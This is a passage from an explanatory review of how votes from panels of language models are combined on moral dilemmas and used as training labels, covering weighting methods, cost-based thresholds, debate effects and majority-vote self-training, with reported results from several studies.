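4. Estimate the rates again from the new probabilities, and repeat until they stop changing.

The method assumes that voters err independently once the correct answer is fixed. If they do, agreement is a sign of accuracy, because voters who are usually right will usually agree with each other. But voters with the same bias also agree with each other, and the method cannot distinguish shared bias from accuracy.

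Suppose five models judge 100 dilemmas, and the loyal action is right in 30 of them. Three models always put care before loyalty, so they are wrong on those 30 and right on the other 70. The remaining two are right on all 100. The majority is wrong on the 30 loyalty dilemmas, so in the second step the three biased models match the provisional answer every time and the two unbiased ones match it only 70 percent of the time. The estimated accuracies are therefore the reverse of the true ones. Reweighting gives the biased models more influence, and repeating the steps does not correct the mistake.

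*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applied the method to its panel, along with two methods that use the answer key. One weights each model by its accuracy, and the other favours models whose errors do not coincide. The table shows the percentage of items each method got right.

| Task | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Accuracy weights | Correlation-based weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0 | 70.7 | 72.2 | 72.4 |
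| SNLI | 77.7 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 78.4 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7 | 89.5 | 88.7 | 86.2 |
| RewardBench | 92.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 94.1 |

The study compares these gains with the gap between the majority's actual accuracy and the accuracy it would have had if the same models erred independently. Dawid-Skene and accuracy weighting closed at most 11 percent of that gap, and Dawid-Skene made the result worse on MNLI. Correlation-based weights closed about 21 percent on RewardBench but lost 2.5 points on AlphaNLI, so they are hard to rely on.

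Accuracy weighting was unlikely to help this panel, because all nine models were right between 64 and 72 percent of the time on MNLI. With weights that similar, any five models outweigh the other four, so the weights do little except break ties, which occurred on 11 of the 1,000 items. The experiment shows that weighting does little to improve a panel of about equally accurate models. It is a poor test of weighting for panels whose members differ widely in accuracy, such as the 15 models that answered questions about Colombian law.

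Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, trained a separate program to choose among the answers of three small models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The program used how similar the answers were, features of the written reasoning, each model's stated confidence and its past accuracy on the same kind of question. On questions about mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions, the best version was 8.1 points more accurate than a majority vote and 4.6 points more accurate than the best single model.

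These figures need checking, since Kallem reports drawing 1,000 questions from TruthfulQA, which has only 817. If the gain is real, it comes from the text of the answers and from about 3,200 questions with known answers, and a simple count uses neither. To train the same program on moral dilemmas, a researcher would have to use annotators' verdicts as the answer key. The program would then learn which model best predicts the annotators' verdicts.

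### Thresholds that reflect the cost of a mistake

A majority rule gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, even when one is worse. Suppose a school counsellor asks five models whether it is acceptable to tell a pupil's parents something the pupil said in confidence. The counsellor treats a wrong approval as four times as bad as a wrong refusal, because a disclosure cannot be taken back, but after a wrong refusal the counsellor can still tell the parents next week.

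Suppose telling the parents is acceptable in 50 of 100 such cases. Each model approves 80 percent of the time in those cases and 30 percent of the time in the others, and the models err independently.

| Votes needed to approve | Wrong approvals | Wrong refusals | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 8.2 | 2.9 | 35.5 |
| 4 of 5 | 1.5 | 13.1 | 19.3 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.1 | 33.6 | 34.1 |

Requiring four votes nearly halves the harm from mistakes, even though the number of mistakes rises from 11 to about 15. If both kinds of mistake were equally bad, a simple majority would be best.

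Li and Hai use the same reasoning in their 28-model study. For a rule that approves when at least $k$ voters do, they define the loss as

$$\Pr(\text{refuse} \mid \text{should approve}) + \kappa \, \Pr(\text{approve} \mid \text{should refuse}),$$

where $\kappa$ is the cost of a wrong approval relative to a wrong refusal, multiplied by the odds that a case deserves refusal. In the counsellor's example those odds are even, so $\kappa$ is 4. They estimated each model's error rates on half of the items, chose the threshold with the lowest predicted loss for each of five values of $\kappa$ between 0.25 and 4, and tested it on the other half.

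The average loss, multiplied by 100, was 60.25 under majority rule. Thresholds chosen as if the models erred independently reduced it to 52.50, and allowing for correlated errors reduced it further to 50.77. About four fifths of the improvement came from taking losses into account. Modelling the correlation accounted for only the remaining 1.73 units (95 percent interval 0.68 to 2.33), although it changed the chosen threshold in 41 percent of cases.

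Correlation weakens the protection that a strict threshold gives. If the counsellor's five models always voted together, they would wrongly approve 15 cases and wrongly refuse 10 under any threshold, for a penalty of 70. Li and Hai also show that when errors are more strongly correlated on cases that deserve refusal, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than approval by fewer voters.

A threshold reflects the stakes but provides no evidence about which verdict is correct. Choosing it well also requires the models' error rates, which Li and Hai could estimate because their factual, mathematical and programming tasks had known answers. Deciding how much worse one mistake is than the other is itself a moral judgment. A counsellor who worries most that parents will never learn their child is in danger would weigh the mistakes the other way, and the same votes could then lead to the opposite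 advice.

### Choosing members with complementary errors

The most accurate models do not always make the best panel. Suppose three models are each wrong on 20 of 100 cases. If they are all wrong on the same 20, their majority is right on 80. If no two of them are wrong on the same case, their majority is right on all 100. So adding a somewhat less accurate model can improve a panel more than adding a more accurate one that makes the same mistakes as the panel.

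Turkmen and colleagues built panels on this principle from 12 models, using yes-or-no medical questions. They started with the most accurate model and kept adding the model whose vote added the most information about the correct answer, given the votes they already had. The first five were GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Picking by accuracy alone put four OpenAI models first.

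On the medical questions, the complementary panel of five had an error rate of 16.3 percent, compared with 17.0 percent for the panel chosen by accuracy. On a broader set of exam questions, the gain with six members was also small, with rates of 14.1 and 14.9 percent. In one run, GPT-5-chat alone was wrong on about 16.9 percent of the medical questions, so the panel chosen by accuracy was no better than its best member, and the complementary panel was better by only about half a percentage point.

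A method that penalised overlap in the models' answers, without considering which errors they shared, did worse. It picked Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-nano as its second and third members, which were each right only about two thirds of the time, and the group's error rate levelled off at around 17.3 percent.

The better selection depended on a record of mistakes on nearly 6,700 questions with known answers. Turkmen and colleagues also used that record to combine the votes, by checking which answer had usually been correct for each pattern of votes. For moral questions, the closest equivalent is a record of when each model disagrees with human annotators. Choosing models that disagree with the annotators on different cases would bring the panel's majority closer to the annotators' majority, including where the annotators are wrong.

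### The surprisingly popular answer

In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a voting rule that can select a minority's answer and needs no answer key. Each voter gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. The winner is the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets a larger share of the votes than people predicted.

Suppose people vote on whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65 percent say yes. Those who say yes expect 90 percent of voters to agree with them. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that many people think it is Philadelphia, so they expect 75 percent to say yes. The average prediction for yes is about 85 percent, but yes got only 65 percent, so "no", the correct answer, is surprisingly popular.

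The proof assumes that voters reason in the same way from different evidence. An answer then gets more votes if it is true than if it is false. Voters who are unsure whether it is true predict a vote share between the two, so the true answer gets more votes than predicted.

Moral disagreement may not work like this. Suppose 30 percent of voters think that even a white lie is wrong, but voters predicted, on average, that only 20 percent would. The rule picks the minority's view whether they noticed something about lying that everyone else missed or merely had a strict upbringing and there were more of them than people realised.

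A researcher could easily ask each model on a panel to predict the others' verdicts, which would add information that the votes do not contain. But if every model has learned the same mistaken view, none has the special evidence that the "surprisingly popular" rule is designed to find. The predictions could also be systematically wrong. If models expect a 60–40 split because people divide that way, but the panel votes 90–10, the majority answer becomes surprisingly popular only because models are more uniform than people.

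Turkmen and colleagues cite related work by Ai and colleagues (2025), which combines language models' votes, weighting them using second-order statistics, roughly how each model's answers correlate with the others'.

### Different wordings, personas and ethical theories

A researcher can vary one model's answers, for example by rewording the dilemma, instead of adding models. Rewording can show that a verdict depends on the wording, but it does little to correct errors that the model makes under every version. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, rewording left the correlation between the models' errors almost unchanged.

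Adding randomness to a model's answers is no substitute for using different models either. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) asked three models to estimate people's weight, the weight of small objects and the prices of products from photographs. For the two weight tasks, they also asked each model 15 times at each of five temperatures. Taking the median of one answer from each model at temperature zero was the most effective strategy, and varying the temperature brought no significant benefit. In one example, two models guessed too low and the third too high. Yes-or-no verdicts do not allow errors to cancel in this way.

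Varied answers are also easy to mistake for independent errors. Suppose a model is always right on 80 of 100 dilemmas and always wrong on the other 20, so its samples never disagree and their error correlation is 1. Now suppose personas reverse each verdict at random with probability 0.2. Two samples will disagree on 32 percent of the dilemmas, and the error correlation falls to 0.26. By Kish's formula, the ceiling on the effective number of votes rises from 1 to 3.8. Yet a majority vote over many samples is still right on the same 80 dilemmas and wrong on the same 20, while the accuracy of a single sample falls from 80 to 68 percent.

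Assigning ethical theories, as Lee and colleagues did with their five kinds of moral philosopher, produces variety that is less random. The answers can show a user what each theory implies, but the result of a vote depends heavily on which theories the researcher included. In the footbridge case, pushing the man will probably win by two votes to one if the researcher includes two versions of utilitarianism and one theory based on duties, and will probably lose if those numbers are reversed.

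*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* tested personas on its collection of Reddit dilemmas. Telling models to answer as someone of a particular age and gender did not bring their verdicts closer to people's. Adding a political leaning, which the researchers inferred from where commenters posted, did not help either.

The paper's own method, Dynamic Moral Profiling, worked much better. For each topic, the researchers counted how often people's explanations mentioned each of 60 values, such as honesty or child welfare. For each answer, they drew a few values at random according to these frequencies, weighted them, and told the model to judge the dilemma by that profile. One profile might give most weight to honesty and another to family harmony.

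The average gap between the share of people who approved and the share of answers that approved was 22 percentage points for the panel of different models, and it fell to 8. The paper reports this as a 64.3 percent improvement. The ten most common values dropped from 81.6 to 51.3 percent of the models' mentions of values. Profiles built from the six broad categories of Moral Foundations Theory did not improve on the panel, so the more specific values seem to matter.

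On the most divided dilemmas, the gap fell from 31 points to 5, which is surprisingly low. Even if a model's probability of approving exactly matched the human share, 32 answers would by chance miss that share by about 7 points on average. Divided dilemmas may have received more than the average 32 judgments, which would reduce this noise. The value frequencies came from explanations of the same dilemmas, and the paper describes no separate test set, so the method may work less well on new ones.

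The improvement, if it holds up, comes from information about what people care about. A majority vote taken afterwards would at best give the same verdict as a poll of those people.

### Discussion before the vote

Discussion can improve a vote when voters know different things. If only one voter knows that the mother had asked the sister to warn her about money trouble, that voter could correct all the others' votes by telling them. But the models on a panel usually read the same description, so they can exchange arguments but not new facts.

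Discussion also makes votes less independent. Five independent voters who are each right 60 percent of the time reach the correct majority verdict 68 percent of the time. If they all adopt the first speaker's verdict instead, the vote is unanimous but right only 60 percent of the time. A 5–0 vote after such a discussion is therefore no stronger evidence than a 3–2 vote among independent voters.

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) studied how discussion affects moral verdicts. They tested six models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, on dilemmas in which harming someone benefits more people. Each model first rated on its own how acceptable the harmful choice was, from 1 to 7. Then two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to work towards a shared judgment. After the discussion,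 each copy gave a final rating in private.

All six models rated the harm as more acceptable after discussion, though for GPT-4.1 the change was significant only in groups of three. In personal dilemmas, such as the footbridge case, discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8. It made no significant difference in impersonal dilemmas, such as the trolley problem.

Earlier experiments found a similar shift in groups of people, which one paper attributed to greater attention to consequences. The cause in models is less clear. Keshmirian and colleagues write that groups became more impartial, meaning more equally concerned for everyone, but their table shows no model with a significant increase in impartiality and three with significant decreases. The table also shows that five of the six models became more willing to cause harm as a means to a good end, which fits the main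 result better.

Copies of one model have the same training, and all of them had read the same dilemma, so the shift did not come from sharing information that only some of them had. It may have come from the instruction to seek agreement, or from writing about the case for six rounds, which the solo models did not do. Either way, a vote taken after discussion could differ from a vote over separate samples, and more samples would not remove the difference. The experiment cannot show whether the change is progress, as a utilitarian may see it, or corruption, as a believer in strict duties may.

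*The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied voters that did have different facts to share. It used 710 Reddit dilemmas on which people had disagreed and 1,044 questions about news stories. GPT-5 broke each story into short factual statements and marked those that could change a reader's judgment. Each model in a group received some of the facts and an assigned position, "yes" or "no". The groups then talked for three rounds, with three arrangements of who could read whose messages.

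The table shows the share of critical facts that no longer appeared in any member's final statement. The ranges cover the three arrangements.

| Model | Reddit dilemmas | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54–65% | 68–73% |
| Gemini 3 | 22–23% | 35–38% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 22–23% | 28–30% |

Interaction greatly increased the loss of critical facts. When GPT-4.1 went through three rounds on the news questions without reading other members' messages, 19 percent of the critical facts disappeared, compared with 68 percent when every member read every message. Some loss is natural in any summary, and a voter can still take account of a fact without repeating it.

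The members' positions converged as the facts disappeared from the discussion. On the Reddit dilemmas, the group's final majority matched the same model's direct answer in 66 to 76 percent of cases, even though the members had started from assigned positions. Much of the discussion thus led back to the model's own leaning, which could have been found with less computation by sampling the model a few times.

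Wan and colleagues also took less controversial dilemmas that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts, and found that groups got 19.2 percent of them wrong. Because the single model was right on every selected case, the groups could only match it or do worse, so this result does not show that discussion lowers accuracy overall. A fair comparison would also include cases that the single model got wrong and count how many the groups corrected.

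Two attempts to preserve the facts had limited success. Telling the models to be stubborn kept their positions apart but saved few additional facts. Groups that mixed GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60 percent of the critical facts on news questions, compared with 36 percent for groups that mixed three versions of GPT. Most of this advantage probably came from including Gemini and Qwen, which lose fewer facts anyway, rather than from diversity. Groups that used only one of these three models kept about 55 percent on average.

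Discussion can also spread one member's error. In a test with GPT-4.1, Wan and colleagues gave one member false information and an opposing position. When all members could read each other's messages, 59 percent of the groups' final outputs contained the false information, although GPT-4.1 had recognised it as false every time it was given the full article. Without discussion, the misinformed member could have influenced the result only through its own vote. Recording each member's verdict before discussion at least preserves the independent votes for comparison.

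### Referring divided cases to people

Disagreement within a panel can be useful even if the majority verdict is not. A user can accept the verdicts on which the models agree and ask people about the rest. The new information then comes from the people, and the votes only determine which questions they are asked.

The votes of the nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* show how well this could work. The table covers the MNLI items on which the models voted for at most two labels. On the other 111 items, all three labels received votes.

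| Vote | Items | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 319 | 90.9% |
| 8–1 | 178 | 78.7% |
| 7–2 | 132 | 62.9% |
| 6–3 | 144 | 64.6% |
| 5–4 | 116 | 46.6% |

The majority was wrong on 280 of the 1,000 items. Sending every item without a unanimous vote to people would leave 29 of those errors, but people would have to judge 681 items. Accepting 8–1 votes as well would reduce their work to 503 items and leave 67 errors. These figures assume that people always give the correct label, which is true here by definition because the answer key was the label chosen by most of 100 people.

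This method cannot detect errors that all the models share, because they produce no disagreement. On moral questions, there may be a fair number of such errors. By the estimate from Machidon and colleagues' figures, three leading models departed together from the annotators' majority on between 13 and 35 of 500 items, and a rule based on disagreement would have sent none of these to a person. If the models' errors had been independent, all three would have departed from the majority on fewer than one item on average. The seller who expected good publicity in return for a nice truck was one of these shared errors.

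A single human reviewer would often have made the errors that the models shared, so referral works better with several reviewers. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine models got wrong, 36 were among the third of items on which people disagreed most, and only 5 were among the third on which they disagreed least. On average, 35 percent of people had chosen the panel's wrong label.

A user can estimate the size of the blind spot by also sending people a random sample of the unanimous verdicts. Scarinci and colleagues did something similar when they had experts check labels that their panel's majority had supported. A small sample gives only a rough estimate, however. If people overturn none of 100 unanimous verdicts, the true overturn rate could still be as high as 3 percent. The check also can't reveal a moral mistake that the reviewers share with the models.

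## Training experiments that use majority verdicts as labels

A developer samples one model several times on each question, or polls a panel of models once, and keeps the majority verdict as the label. The developer then trains a student model to give that label. The student can be the model that voted or a smaller, cheaper one. This training influences every answer the student gives afterwards, whereas a user who takes a vote settles only one question. The method does not require anyone to know the correct answer, which makes it attractive for moral questions but also makes its results hard to check.

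### How many labels a vote can change

The alternative that takes the least compute is to label each dilemma with a single sample. Suppose a model's single samples differ from its most frequent verdict on 5 percent of 1,000 dilemmas. Switching to the most frequent verdict changes at most 50 labels. If there are only two verdicts, each change either corrects an error or introduces one. With 35 corrections and 15 new errors, accuracy rises by 2 points, and with the numbers reversed it falls by 2. Accuracy can't move by more than 5 points in either direction, whatever the standard of correctness. A vote over three samples would change the single-sample label on fewer than 5 percent of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's everyday dilemmas, so 5 percent is a generous figure.

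Training can also remove noise without a vote. Suppose 1,000 similar dilemmas each have one sampled label, and 950 of the labels are "acceptable". A student model that cannot predict which 50 have a different label and always gives its most probable verdict will answer "acceptable" to all 1,000. It has learned the source's usual verdict from single samples, so voting first would have added little.

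The 5-point limit applies to the labels, not to the student. A student can be more accurate than its labels if the labels' mistakes are scattered, because such mistakes don't form a pattern that it could apply to new cases. But if the source has a consistent bias, such as always condemning people who break a confidence, thousands of labels will reflect it and the student will learn it as a rule.

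### Hard labels and vote shares

A label that records only the winner is called a hard label. A 55–45 split and a unanimous vote produce the same hard label, so the student learns to be equally sure of both. The developer can train on the vote shares instead. If a share $s$ of the votes is "acceptable" and the student gives that verdict probability $q$, the usual training loss is

$$-s\log q-(1-s)\log(1-q),$$

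which is lowest at $q=s$. Training on hard labels replaces $s$ with 1 or 0 and pushes $q$ towards certainty.

Training on vote shares preserves the information that a case is close, but also the noise. A student model that has learned a 55–45 split will give the minority verdict 45 percent of the time, so asking it once is no more reliable than asking its source model once. Training on hard labels makes the student's single answers stable but hides how close the vote was. The label itself is also unstable in close cases. If the source model's true probability of answering "acceptable" is 0.55, the majority of 25 samples will be "unacceptable" about 31 percent of the time.

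*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises majority labels for discarding the spread of answers, and adds that the majority may reflect a systematic bias. Training on vote shares instead solves only the first problem. If a panel splits 90–10 in favour of a wrong verdict, a student model trained on the shares learns to give that verdict 90 percent of the time.

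### Self-training on majority answers

The method began with mathematics and other questions that have answer keys. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, had Google's PaLM-540B answer each training question 32 times, kept all the lines of reasoning that ended in the most common answer, and trained the model on them. They used correct answers only to score the trained model on separate test questions. The table shows accuracy in percent. ANLI refers to two sets of sentence pairs that the model had to classify by their logical relation.

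| Task | Single answer before | Vote before | Single answer after | Vote after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.5 | 74.4 | 73.5 | 82.1 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 70.6 | 78.2 | 76.2 | 83.0 |
| ARC (school science) | 85.2 | 88.7 | 88.3 | 89.8 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 86.4 | 90.0 | 93.0 | 94.4 |
| ANLI-A2 | 58.9 | 64.5 | 65.3 | 66.5 |
| ANLI-A3 | 60.6 | 63.4 | 67.3 | 67.9 |

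After training, a single answer was about as accurate as a vote had been before, and on three of the tasks it was more accurate. The benefit of voting also shrank on every task, from 17.9 to 8.6 points on GSM8K and from 2.8 to 0.6 on ANLI-A3. We would expect this if training had given single answers much of the accuracy that previously required a vote, which would leave less to gain from a second round.

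When Huang and colleagues trained on answers without the reasoning, accuracy on GSM8K rose to only 61.6 percent, compared with 73.5 percent with the reasoning. Moral verdicts labeled only "acceptable" or "unacceptable" would lack reasoning too. The researchers also trained smaller models on PaLM-540B's output, and the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 5.0 to 33.4 percent. A weak student model can thus gain far more than the 5-point limit suggests, because it acquires knowledge from its teacher, and it could acquire the teacher's moral leanings in the same way.

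Wrong labels did limited damage on GSM8K because they usually received few votes. On the graduate science questions that Bahuguna used, however, nearly half of Qwen2.5-7B's majority labels would have been wrong even when at least three quarters of the samples agreed.

### The majority answer as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program rewards some of a model's outputs and adjusts the model to make similar outputs more likely. *TTRL* (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, a version that needs no answer key. The program samples many answers to a question and gives a reward of 1 to each that matches the majority and 0 to the rest. It then repeats the process with the adjusted model, whose new samples determine the next majority. According to *TTRL*, the trained model can beat the original model's majority vote and comes close to a model trained on the true answers.

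Because the model's own majority answers serve as its labels, training can also reinforce its mistakes. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how training rewards a popular false answer, so that its share of the votes grows with each round. If this continued until the samples were unanimous, a single answer would match the model's original majority on every question, unless training on other questions had changed the answer. On the constructed 45/55 set of dilemmas, matching the original majority would lower the accuracy of a single answer from 65 to 45 percent.

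Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two ways in which a majority label can be wrong. For a question with two possible answers, let $B$ be 1 if the model's more probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let $V$ be the probability that a vote over a limited number of samples picks the less probable answer. The label is then wrong with probability

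$$U = B+(1-2B)V.$$

More samples reduce $V$ but don't change $B$. For a dilemma on which the model is right 45 percent of the time, $B$ is 1, so the label is wrong with probability $1-V$, which is 69 percent with 25 samples and 84 percent with 101. Wang and colleagues note that $B$ generally cannot be identified without outside supervision.

They also ran the majority-reward method on five small models. The table gives the average accuracy of a single answer, in percent, before and after training. "Failed" marks runs that collapsed before the end.

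| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 50.7 → 62.3 | 0.8 → failed | 24.1 → 23.5 | 39.5 → 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 63.5 → 70.9 | 2.4 → 3.3 | 29.6 → 28.8 | 53.6 → 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.0 → 79.5 | 6.1 → 17.4 | 34.3 → 36.9 | 72.4 → 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 73.2 → 77.9 | 8.0 → 15.2 | 25.8 → 28.4 | 55.2 → 65.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.3 → 57.4 | 0.3 → failed | 26.4 → 27.9 | 43.5 → failed |

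Every model improved on MATH-500, where wrong answers tend to differ. Results were mixed on the two multiple-choice sets, where wrong answers are more likely to match. When only two verdicts are possible, all wrong answers match. Competence also mattered, since the 7B model gained on all four sets and both failures on AIME came from models that could solve almost none of its problems. The researchers trained and scored each model on the same questions, without showing it the answers, so the gains may be smaller on new questions.

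As Qwen2.5 1.5B trained on AIME 2025, the share of its samples that agreed with the majority rose steadily towards 100 percent. Almost none of the majority labels were correct, and the model's accuracy eventually fell to zero. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so a researcher training a model on them would see only the rising agreement, which would look like progress.

To make votes more stable, Wang and colleagues propose adjusting the model less when its samples are divided. Their method equalled or beat the best of three rivals in 24 of 30 tests, though that count includes two tests in which every method collapsed. It is not designed to correct firm wrong majorities. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when the consensus is strong, which would also reward a strong shared bias. In mathematics, a tool can catch some wrong majorities by checking the answer independently,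 but no such tool exists to check whether the sister acted acceptably.

### Training on the outcome of a debate

In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model answer a question, read one another's reasoning and answer again. They then took the majority answer and trained the model to prefer responses that ended in it over those that did not. They compared this with a similar preference method that used a vote without discussion, and with the majority-reward method. The table shows the change in single-answer accuracy on GSM8K, in percentage points.

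| Model | Majority reward | Preference, no debate | Preference, after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B | +24.5 | +15.9 | +23.8 |
| Llama 3B | −22.3 | +1.6 | +3.7 |
| Phi 4B | +4.8 | +5.9 | +7.3 |
| Llama 8B | −13.5 | +12.9 | +18.2 |

Both Llama models got much worse when trained with the majority reward and better when trained on preferences, although both methods used votes taken without debate. Debate before the vote improved the preference method's results by a further 1.4 to 7.9 points. How a developer trains on majority labels can therefore matter more than whether the voters debated first.

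Training on majority labels also worked about as well as training on correct answers. After reward training, three debating copies of Llama 8B scored 44.8 percent on the MATH benchmark with majority labels and 48.6 percent with correct answers. On GSM8K, they scored 84.2 percent with majority labels and 83.2 percent with correct answers.

Some of the improvement came from learning to finish answers within the experiment's limit of 256 tokens. On GSM8K, the share of Qwen 2B's responses without a readable answer fell from 13.8 to 0.6 percent. Samanta and colleagues present the same model's 16.3-point gain on GPQA as generalisation to an unseen subject, but its score rose from 0.5 percent to only about 17, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among GPQA's usual four options. However, they report that their gains on the main tasks persist without the token limit.

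All these tasks had answer keys, and the researchers warn that the method needs a reasonably competent model and may amplify its existing biases. On moral questions, one concern is that a student trained on verdicts reached after discussion might learn the effects of that discussion and show them even when it answers alone. In the experiments by Keshmirian and colleagues, discussion made copies of a model more willing to accept harm for a greater benefit.

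### A consensus on Reddit dilemmas

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to moral judgment in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*. They took 42,501 dilemmas from the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva also used, and had GPT-4o-mini summarise each one. Several models then scored the narrator's behaviour from 0 (immoral) to 1 (acceptable) under five headings: justice, virtue, deontology, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. The first panel was Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B.

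To combine the scores, Yuan and colleagues adapted the method of Dawid and Skene, which estimates each voter's reliability from the votes alone. They assume that every case is either acceptable or not, and that each model's scores follow one bell curve, cut off at 0 and 1, for acceptable cases and another for unacceptable ones. If $f_{m,1}$ and $f_{m,0}$ are the heights of model $m$'s two curves at the score it gave, the consensus probability that the behaviour is acceptable is

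$$\gamma=\frac{\prod_m f_{m,1}}{\prod_m f_{m,1}+\prod_m f_{m,0}}.$$

The program alternates between estimating the curves and estimating the consensus until both stop changing. A model has more influence on the consensus if its two curves are far apart. GPT-3.5's average scores were 0.55 for acceptable cases and 0.27 for unacceptable ones, while Llama 2's were 0.53 and 0.40.

This target behaves more like a hard label than a vote share. With the published curves, four middling scores of 0.55 produce a consensus probability of about 0.95. Part of the increase is reasonable, because these models rarely give high scores even to acceptable behaviour. The rest comes from multiplying the four scores together as if they were independent evidence. If the four scores together carried only as much evidence as one typical score, the probability would be about 0.68.

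Llama 2 13B deviated most from the consensus on deontology and utilitarianism, so the researchers adjusted it. They copied the tokens that spell each theory's name and trained only the numbers that represent the copies inside the model, along with a small output layer. The training moved the model's predictions towards the consensus probability and penalised large changes in the tokens' meaning.

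The measure of success was the F-score against the consensus, computed after converting every score to "acceptable" or "immoral". The table shows the F-scores, in percent, before and after the adjustment. They depend heavily on how scores of exactly 0.5 are classified.

| Panel | A score of 0.5 counts as | Deontology | Utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models | Immoral | 37.7 → 59.0 | 41.6 → 49.8 |
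| Four models | Acceptable | 56.6 → 68.1 | 65.6 → 68.5 |
| Five models | Immoral | 38.8 → 44.9 | 40.8 → 46.7 |
| Five models | Acceptable | 57.6 → 60.2 | 65.3 → 67.6 |

The 21-point gain on deontology falls to between 11 and 12 points when neutral scores count as acceptable. Much of Llama 2's apparent deviation therefore came from its frequent answers of 0.5, not from different moral judgments. Adding a fifth model, Moonshot, cut the 21-point gain to 6 points, which the researchers attribute to noise that Moonshot added to the consensus.

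In another test, with a panel of four Llama models, the researchers adjusted Llama 2 7B, and its agreement with the consensus fell on both theories. They see this as a strength because the method did not create a consensus where none existed, but the adjustment may simply have failed.

### Wrong or merely alone

Yuan and colleagues say they seek "coherence over correctness", because social dilemmas rarely have objectively correct answers. They also distinguish a plausible minority view from a systematic misunderstanding of a theory. But their sign of misunderstanding is low agreement with the consensus, which a plausible minority view would also produce.

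The researchers argue that if a model can be trained to match the majority verdicts, the consensus probably contains coherent moral knowledge. Successful training shows only that the consensus has a pattern a model can learn. A panel that always put care before loyalty would also produce a pattern, probably an easy one to learn.

A comparison with people gives little reason to treat the consensus as more reliable. On 400 judgments, a consensus of four models without Llama 2 matched people's verdicts 56 percent of the time for deontology and 61 percent for utilitarianism. On the cases that people found totally clear, agreement rose to 68 and 78 percent. In one dilemma, an uncle trades away the games console he gave his nephews, who have been neglecting school because of it. Ten annotators from Asia and ten from Europe both found this acceptable under both theories, but the models' consensus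 was that it was immoral under both. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the consensus can offer a valuable alternative perspective when it differs from people's verdicts. A model that disagrees with the consensus could offer one too, but their method trains the model to disagree less. They did not check whether this training brought Llama 2's verdicts closer to people's.

Better evidence that the deviating model was wrong would have to come from outside the panel. The model might get the story wrong in its explanation, for example by claiming that the uncle kept the money. It might condemn an action "under utilitarianism" only because the action broke a promise, which a philosopher could recognise as a misuse of the theory. It might reverse its verdict when someone retells the same events. If none of this happens, reviewers could read both sides' reasons without knowing which side had the majority.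 If they preferred the panel's reasons in 150 of 200 disagreements, that would be some evidence against the model, though the reviewers could share the panel's bias.

None of these experiments tested whether training on a panel's moral verdicts reduces bias or spreads it. A test could start with omission bias, since Lee and colleagues' paired questions can reveal it even when the morally correct answers are unknown. Researchers could train copies of one student model on single-sample labels, majority labels and vote shares, then compare how often each copy prefers inaction in both versions of a new case. Labels from a moderately biased panel would probably reduce the bias of a student that strongly prefers inaction, such as Gemma 3 12B, and increase the bias of one that rarely does, such as GPT-4o.
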